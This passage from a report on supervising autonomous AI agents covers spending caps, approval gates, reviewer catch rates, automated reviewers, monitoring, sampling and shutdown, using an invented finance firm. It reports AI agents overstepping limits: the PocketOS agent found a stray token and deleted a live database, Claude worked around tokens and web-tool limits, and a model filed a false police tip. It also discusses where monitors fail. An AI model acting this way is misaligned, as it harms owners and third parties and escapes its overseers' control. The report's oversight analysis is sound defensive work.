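Without the cap, someone would have to check twice a day to bring the exposure down to $100,000. The cap also removes the need to rely on a forecast of forty invoices a day. A fraudster who sent 400 a day would raise the first figure to $10 million, but the cap would still hold. A limit on the number of payments per day would help in the same way.

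The payment system has to enforce the cap and count spending across all runs. If each run checked the day's total separately, two simultaneous runs could both find $5,000 remaining and both spend it.

A low cap also delays payments to honest suppliers. A daily cap of $20,000 spread over 40 invoices allows an average of $500 each, and anything above the cap has to wait for the next day or go to a person. At Northmoor, a single £8,400 payment to Eskdale would use up 42% of a £20,000 cap. Northmoor would do better to set the cap a little above what it pays on a normal busy day.

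The calculation assumes that each check finds every wrong payment. It also counts only money that goes out, so it would have put Northmoor's exposure to the closed invoice at zero, although the mistake cost Eskdale overdraft interest.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Money limits say nothing about actions such as closing an invoice or deleting a file. For these, a company can grant authority according to how easily it could reverse the result. Northmoor's version might look like this:

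| Action | Can Northmoor reverse it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, draft a payment | Nothing to reverse | The agent acts freely |
| Schedule a payment for the 30th | Yes, until the 30th | The agent acts, within the invoice limit and the daily cap |
| Close an invoice as a duplicate | Yes, but the supplier goes unpaid until someone notices | The agent acts and notifies the supplier |
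| Send money the same day | Often not | A person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The record yes, money already sent often not | A person makes the change, and the agent's credential does not allow it |

The third row shows why a company should ask who would notice a mistake and how soon, as well as whether it can be reversed. Northmoor could have reopened Eskdale's invoice with one click on any day that summer, but nobody knew there was anything to reopen. A short email to Eskdale would probably have prompted a phone call within days.

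Executives seem to want software to enforce such limits. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 80% said it was critical or highly critical to have automatic safeguards that block agents that break company policy.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent with a valid credential deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the hosting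 company, Railway, also accepted it for deleting volumes. The volume held the live database and its backups, and a single call erased both in nine seconds.

A person appears to have started the session. Crane mentions no schedule or event, and when he asked the agent to explain itself, it replied in part, "you never asked me to delete anything." ICAEW reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop the deletion. On that evidence, PocketOS was not using a trigger-driven agent. The case still applies to such agents because the token would have worked just as well with nobody present. It also shows that a person's presence is little protection against an action that takes nine seconds.

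Written instructions did not help either. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The rule it quoted to Crane refers to git, a tool for managing versions of code, so read literally, that rule did not cover a call to a hosting service. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice and that the token system and the service itself must enforce the restrictions.

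The deletion affected people who had never heard of the agent. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane's team started from a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane, and that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

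Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies on Railway's behalf that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but admits that the token creation process did not make this obvious. Crane needed a limit on which actions the token could perform, because a token for managing the live service's domains probably has to reach the live environment, where the database also was. Only Railway's option for outside apps, which act with permissions that a user has specifically granted, seems to come close.

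A token limited to changing domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have prevented most of the loss. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which software uses, took effect immediately. This difference had already affected another customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard.

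After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with that delay in place he could have undone the deletion the same afternoon. If an unattended agent deleted something less conspicuous and its owner checked only every five working days, the 48 hours would run out before the owner noticed.

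## Approval before action: what human and automated reviewers catch

Northmoor's agent pays most invoices by itself, but company rules leave same-day transfers and payments of £10,000 or more to a person. A company can enforce such a rule with an approval gate, a point where the workflow stops until a person or a program allows the next action. A gate helps only if the reviewer can tell bad actions from good ones, and people who review many requests seem to do this poorly.

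### How an approval gate works

Suppose Eskdale bills £12,600 for 60 boards, and the agent matches the invoice and tries to schedule the payment. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that ordinary software then sort the action by risk, using fixed rules about the type of action, what it affects and anything unusual about the request. It suggests letting the agent read freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A model may also assess the risk, but the fixed rules determine the final risk level.

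Because of the sum, the workflow pauses and issues a token that lets it resume at the same step. Before notifying Priya Nair, the software saves what she needs to decide: the proposed payment, the agent's reasoning, the documents behind it and the likely consequences. She approves or refuses in a separate application, which returns the token, and the workflow continues or stops. If she does not answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer. If nobody answers, the workflow defaults to a safe option, usually blocking the action. A log records who answered, when, and what they decided.

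AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action without its context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). Prompts usually show a command instead of its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

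### When nobody is there to answer

Nair is asleep at 2:40 a.m., so the approval request may wait. Early versions of Anthropic's scheduled tasks had no approval prompts during a run. An automated reviewer now handles most actions, but Anthropic still makes some wait for the owner, who has to open the run to answer. Waiting until breakfast is fine for a payment due on the 30th but may be too long for a repair to a failing website.

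Other products limit what an agent can do instead of requiring approval for its actions. OpenAI's *Automations* describes recurring coding tasks that run without approvals wherever the customer's policy allows it. The tasks run in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, and any tool call that would exceed those limits fails. Customers can remove the limits, but OpenAI warns that doing so makes unattended runs riskier.

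A backlog also encourages reviewers to approve requests in bulk. If Nair arrives at nine to find 30 requests and several impatient suppliers, she may approve every request in a few minutes. She could also approve in bulk beforehand, with a standing rule. AWS notes that a person then exercises judgement when granting the rule rather than when the agent acts, and advises tying each grant to a specific command or resource. Users often grant far more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of those rules allowed any command, or something close to it.

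### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent outlines its intended work before starting. Anthropic sees this difference as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

The percentages alone do not show this. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99% of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

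People's own accounts fit Anthropic's interpretation better. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. The researchers argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A user who always approves may therefore not want the tool to stop asking.

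Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which was not a significant difference. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

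### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Measuring what reviewers catch requires planting requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

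The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Therefore, 110 commands got past both, and combining the two reviews would have raised the total stopped only from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to read requests less closely after seeing many of them. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

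Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read the approval requests than a developer protecting her own database would. But even if the human rate tripled, it would be less than half the automated rate.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

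This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The sessions were also not a random sample, and Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have produced serious harm at the same rate per session.

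### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which most actions skip review. The agent can freely read, search, and edit files inside the project, where version control lets the user undo changes. A classifier, which is a second language model, allows or blocks each remaining action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

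The classifier first gives a quick verdict that leans towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, it reviews the case again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, adding this second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

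In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated consent to one action as consent to another. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This judgement is harder with trigger-driven agents, because the saved prompt is often the only user message. "Pay every valid invoice by its due date" could look like consent to almost any payment. Anthropic does tell the agent that a saved prompt is not consent. However, the 52 cases came from its employees' sessions and may be a poor guide to unattended runs.

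When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without an interface for asking, it ends the process.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, though Trębacz and colleagues caution that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of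 security".

Cursor, whose coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, has since made an automated reviewer the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and interrupts about 7% of chats at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, and repeated the tests to find inconsistent verdicts. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions, so the low interruption rate isn't evidence that it catches them.

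### A thousand prompts a day

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 permission prompts a day, and one of them is dangerous. Over 30 days that makes 30 dangerous prompts, and the number missed is

missed = 30 × (1 − share stopped)

At the testers' rate, people would miss 30 × 0.864 = 25.9, or about 26. At auto mode's rate on the same commands, the automated reviewer would miss 30 × 0.11 = 3.3, or about three. The result depends heavily on which measured rate one uses:

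| Reviewer | Share stopped | Missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, whole sample | 13.6% | 25.9 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 28.5 |
| Auto mode, on the testers' commands | 89% | 3.3 |
| Auto mode, on 52 real cases | 83% | 5.1 |

The automated reviewer would also block 0.4% of safe actions, or about four a day and 120 over the month. Roughly four out of five of its blocks would therefore be mistakes. After most of these, the agent would only have to try again, but a person asked to look at every block would soon come to expect false alarms.

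The arithmetic assumes that each miss is independent, but a model that misreads one kind of request may misread it every time. The three misses could therefore be the same mistake, which would continue until someone noticed it.

### Why the rates may not transfer

People do much better in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually stopped 59.6% of these oversteps, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

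Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, and they saw only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad prompt in a long run of good ones. Some of the seven out-of-bounds actions were also a matter of taste. Most people were happy to let the assistant phone the airport, for example. The managers in the org-chart experiment fell in between, at about 41% under the "tool" label.

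For a second group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first. It referred all seven out-of-bounds actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that detects every problem can still fail to prevent nearly half of them if all it does is refer them to a person.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of the seven out-of-bounds actions. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and, when prompted, approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the others. Still, it suggests that writing rules in advance helps little if most of them leave the decision until later.

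Northmoor differs from all of these settings. Nair reads supplier names and sums, which she understands better than most developers understand a long shell command, so she might well stop more than 13.6% of bad payments. An automated reviewer tuned on code might stop fewer than 89% of them. Neither would necessarily have kept Eskdale's second invoice from being closed, because the prompt "Close as duplicate?" would have looked reasonable next to a note that Eskdale repeats invoices.

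### Plans, actions or only the irreversible steps

A company can ask people to approve the agent's plan, each of its actions, or only the few steps that nobody can undo.

A plan gives the reviewer one document to read instead of hundreds of prompts, and she can correct a misunderstanding before it spreads. But reviewers skim plans too. Of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six described skimming or rushing through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Felder and colleagues also cite research showing that coding agents frequently depart from their plans. Yet several of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did.

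Presenting plans better may help reviewers. Felder and colleagues built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets the reviewer challenge each one. The 16 developers who tried it reported feeling more in control than with ordinary plans, but they spent longer reviewing.

Nobody is present to approve a plan each time a trigger-driven agent starts a run. The nearest equivalent is to approve the procedure once, before it goes live. In January, Nair could have reviewed how the agent handles part-deliveries, repeated invoices and changed bank details. Ordinary software could then have held every run to the limits she set.

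Approving every action takes the most attention. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and at that pace 1,000 prompts a day would take more than two hours. The tester results suggest that most of that time would be wasted.

Asking people to review only rare, irreversible steps fits what they say they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice can be consistent with its study, because an engineer who sees two such requests a week, on a system she knows, works under very different conditions from a tester on her sixtieth prompt.

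But none of these studies tested whether people catch more when asked rarely. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fewer prompts are probably not enough. The prompt also has to show what the action will do, and the reviewer needs time to check it. If only three requests a day reach Nair, she can phone the supplier about each one.

On this evidence, a company like Northmoor would do best to block what it can with fixed limits, have an automated reviewer check most of the rest, and have a person review the few payments it could not recover.

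### Who answers when software gave the approval

When an automated reviewer approves a bad payment, accountability falls on the people who let it approve payments and on those who built it.

How a developer and its customer share accountability depends partly on who wrote which rules. Anthropic writes the fixed part of its reviewer's instructions, which covers how to work out what an action really does and whether the user authorised it. Customers can add which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. If Northmoor had a reviewer like this and a payment went wrong because of an exception Northmoor wrote, Northmoor would have to explain the exception. If the reviewer misread Nair's consent, the developer would have more to explain. Northmoor would still have to say why it relied on the reviewer for that kind of payment, especially if the developer had published a miss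 rate and advised human review for high-stakes actions.

A company can move from human to automated approval without anyone there choosing to, because a supplier changed a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already set something else. A company that didn't notice the change would struggle to give the reasons that Baum and colleagues expect from whoever delegates. Administrators can make the choice themselves by fixing the mode for the whole organisation or turning auto mode off.

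Requiring human approval does not solve the problem either. Among Yan's participants with standing rules, 148 out-of-bounds actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. If Nair had to click through 1,000 prompts a day, the log would show her approval beside every bad payment she missed, even though Northmoor had given her a task at which almost anyone would fail. Her finance director should then have to answer for the approval process, including how many requests she received, what each one showed, and whether anyone had ever planted a bad payment to see if she would catch it.

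## Monitoring, interruption and review after the fact

Most of Northmoor's runs never reach an approval gate. People can still supervise those runs by watching them live, interrupting them, taking over cases, checking a sample afterwards or shutting the agent down.

| Form of supervision | What the supervisor sees | How fast they can act | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Each action as it happens, or an alert from software | Software acts before the tool call runs; a person needs seconds to hours | The monitor was built to look for something else |
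| Interruption | A run in progress | Seconds, if someone is watching | Nobody is watching |
| Escalation | One case and the agent's question | As soon as someone answers, while the case waits | The agent treats a problem as routine |
| Sampling | The record of a finished run | Days to months later | The bad run is outside the sample, or the reviewer misses the error |
| Shutdown | The alarm or complaint that prompted it | Seconds, once someone decides | Triggers or scheduled payments stay active |

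### Watching a run as it happens

Many actions, like the nine-second PocketOS deletion, finish before a person can react, so software has to stop them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's own tests for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike auto mode, it looks for only a few danger signs and ends the run at the first one.

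A monitor like this would not flag an agent that closes a valid invoice, because closing invoices is part of the job. Northmoor could catch that mistake by monitoring results instead of actions. Accountants already use a report of goods received but not invoiced, which lists deliveries that have no matching bill. Eskdale's second delivery of 40 boards should have appeared there soon after the agent closed the invoice, if the ledger counts a delivery as not invoiced when its invoice has been closed as a duplicate.

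Someone also has to see the alert. If the monitor only emails Priya Nair at 2:40 a.m., the agent can carry on for six hours before she reads the message. Northmoor could have the alarm pause the agent until a person restarts it, which would do little harm when most payments are not due for days.

### Interrupting a run

The best data on interruption come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a usage study that includes data on interactive Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

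Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent, stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up earlier may also have differed from the start.

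Most interruptions probably had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have stopped a damaging action, but the study does not count those separately. The higher interruption rate therefore shows that experienced users were still paying attention at least some of the time, but not that they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

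These users were also at their keyboards. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even in January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Nobody waits for the result when Northmoor's agent starts a run at night, so an interruption rate from Claude Code is almost useless for predicting how often anyone would interrupt that agent.

Interrupting a run can also leave work half done. If Nair stops a run after it has scheduled a payment but before it has updated the ledger, the invoice will still be open when the next run starts. She has to check what the first run changed before she lets the agent continue.

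### How often a person seems to be involved

The other part of the study covers software that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude label each one. About 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) seemed irreversible. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

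The 73% estimate could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, "no human involvement" was nearly always correct, but Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate as an upper bound. But the estimate could also miss human review, because a customer's staff may check the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

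The sample also counts tool calls instead of agents, so a coding agent that makes 300 edits counts 300 times as much as an agent that sends one payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Because Claude judged each call by itself, the 0.8% leaves out harm from reversible actions that nobody noticed. Claude would probably have labelled the closing of Eskdale's invoice as reversible.

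A few groups of calls in the study resemble the work of trigger-driven agents. On Claude's ten-point scales, routine checks of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and watching email for urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving medical records for a user scored 4.4 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

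All of this evidence comes from one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but these were also interactive, so neither set shows how often people check runs that began without them.

### When the agent hands over a case

An agent can also stop and ask for help. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and that product features may account for some of the pauses.

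Sometimes the agent tries to get around the obstacle instead, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for another token. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar cases in which Claude worked around a token or a fee to reach restricted data, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it reported "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

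A company should therefore let ordinary software detect as many of the conditions for escalation as it can. It also has to decide who receives each case and what happens until that person answers. Northmoor's rules might look like this:

| Condition | What detects it | Who receives the case | Until someone answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice and the order disagree | The agent's comparison | A clerk, the same working day | The invoice stays open |
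| The bank details differ from the supplier file | Software that compares the two | A clerk, who phones the supplier on the number already on file | No payment leaves |
| The agent tries to close an invoice whose number is new to the ledger | The ledger | A clerk, the same working day | The invoice stays open |
| A system refuses the agent access twice | The workflow software | Nair and the IT team | The run ends |

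Northmoor's original rules lacked the third condition, which would have sent Eskdale's invoice to a clerk. Without it, the agent would ask about the invoice only if it detected a problem itself.

Escalation rules that are too broad send people so many cases that they stop reading them carefully, as happens with approval prompts. Northmoor can check for this by recording how often clerks change what the agent proposed. If clerks agree with the agent in 99% of cases, either the rule catches too many harmless invoices or the clerks are approving cases without checking them. Northmoor could find out which by planting a few incorrect invoices. Escalation records contain only the cases the agent handed over, so Northmoor also has to read runs that weren't escalated to find cases that should have been.

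### What a random sample catches

Suppose a reviewer checks a random share *s* of finished runs and spots the error in a bad run with probability *d*. She then catches any given bad run with probability *p* = *s* × *d*. Let *E* be the expected number of bad runs up to and including the first one she catches. The first bad run adds one to the count. With probability 1 − *p* she misses it and is back where she started, so

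E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

and therefore

E = 1/p = 1/(s × d)

If she checks 5% of runs and spots half the errors she reads, E = 1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40. On average, 39 bad runs go through before she catches one. About one time in twenty, the first catch comes after more than 118 bad runs.

If an agent handles 40 invoices a day and one run in 200 is bad, a bad run occurs on average every five working days.

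| Share checked | Chance of spotting the error | Bad runs up to the first one caught | Working days until then | Runs to read each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 40 | 200 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 22 | 111 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 8 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

The figures are averages for an invented company. With a 5% sample, the first catch would take more than nine months. Since only the product of *s* and *d* matters, doubling a reviewer's chance of spotting an error helps as much as doubling the number of runs they read. The value of 0.5 for *d* may be too high, because managers in the org-chart experiment caught about 41% of planted errors under the "tool" label. At that rate, the expected number rises from 40 to 49.

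The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to spot each error. If one misleading note caused all the bad runs, it may also mislead her into accepting every one of them. In that case a larger sample will not help, and she needs evidence from outside the run, such as the warehouse's record of deliveries.

Northmoor can also sample some kinds of run more heavily than others. If only ten runs a month end with the agent closing an invoice, a clerk can read all ten. With *s* equal to 1 for those runs and *d* still 0.5, the first wrongful closure the clerk catches would be, on average, the second to occur.

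Software can read far more runs than people can, but like them it can only find problems in the runs it is given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

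Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Simple checks for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This gives much better coverage than a random sample, but it would miss any incident that left none of the signs the simple checks looked for.

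### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

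Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a small news site's article that draws on a local television report. If that date is right, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days later, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

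The spam filter kept the tip from misleading investigators, but it also meant no detective could phone to ask about it. In the Eskdale case, the supplier's complaint revealed the mistake. When the people affected don't know what happened, the company running the agent has to find the mistake in its own records.

Reviewing a 5% sample would probably have missed this run, since with *d* at 0.5 it has only a 2.5% chance of catching any single bad run. The search of 481 million transcripts might also have missed it, even if the run was among them, because that search was for serious security incidents and Anthropic considers the cases in its October report significantly less severe. A program that listed every form the model submitted to an outside website would have given reviewers much less to read, and could have raised an alarm the same night.

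The instructions may also have contributed to the mistake. If they warned the model only against destructive submissions, as Novaknown's headline suggests, it could have treated a witness form as harmless. A ban on submitting any form to a real website would have been clearer, and software could have enforced it.

Anthropic judged that the cases it reported had "minimal real-world impact". The police stressed that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called on technology companies to prevent false submissions. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent the same mistake in those tests, but companies whose agents need outside websites to do their work can't cut off access.

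### Shutting an agent down

Stopping one run does not shut down a trigger-driven agent, because the next email will start another. To stop its agent completely, Northmoor would have to take several steps:

1. Turn off the trigger, so that no new runs start.
2. End any runs in progress.
3. Cancel the agent's credential, in case another program still uses it.
4. Check the payments that the agent has scheduled, since a payment set for the 30th will otherwise still go out.
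5. Give the waiting invoices to clerks, and decide which ones the agent should process after a restart.

Someone has to be able to take the first three steps when Nair is asleep, and that person needs permission to act on a suspicion, because an employee who expects blame for every late payment may wait for proof while the agent keeps making the same mistake. Northmoor should also rehearse the procedure, since clerks who have not paid an invoice by hand for a year may struggle to take over.

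Developers have begun to write rules that require their models to accept shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct intended to keep humans in meaningful control of advanced AI (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

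A model that followed these rules would not show the persistence that Anthropic found in Claude. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models will comply. Microsoft does not assume that they will, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) lists loss of control among the risks the company tracks, including models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down.

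In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies using an advanced model should treat it like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and should ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). This is the safer approach for a company like Northmoor, because cancelling a credential works whether or not the model cooperates.

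Someone can stop an agent mid-task only if they know that the task has gone wrong. A payment run at 2:40 a.m. may last only a few minutes, so in practice the monitoring software would have to stop the run, and Nair would decide in the morning whether to restart the agent.

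## Named owners and the workers who answer for an agent

Priya Nair can restart the agent, or change the rule that caused its mistake, only if Northmoor gave her the means to do so when it recorded her as the named owner. If it gave her only the title, she will have to explain failures she could not foresee or prevent. Recording an owner's name helps people find and stop a fault, but it is fair to blame the owner only for what she had the means to know and change.

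### What the advice asks for

Naming an owner is now common advice. SmarterArticles reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, after polling their panel on autonomous agents, told companies to "name a human accountable for every decision". They reasoned that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept "the AI agent" as an answer.

An agent's owner can answer for the rules behind its decisions and for how often she checked the results, but she cannot answer for each decision individually. An agent that handles 40 invoices a day makes about 10,000 payment decisions in a working year, and its owner will see few of them.

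A company also has to know which agents it has. Nearly all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted an inventory that lists each agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is active. Some companies have thousands of agents, because employees with no technical training can now build them. The practitioners also wanted an "agent card" for each agent, a short description similar to a nutrition label. The card would name the agent's owner and developer, list the tools and other agents it works with, and give evidence that it has only the access its job requires.

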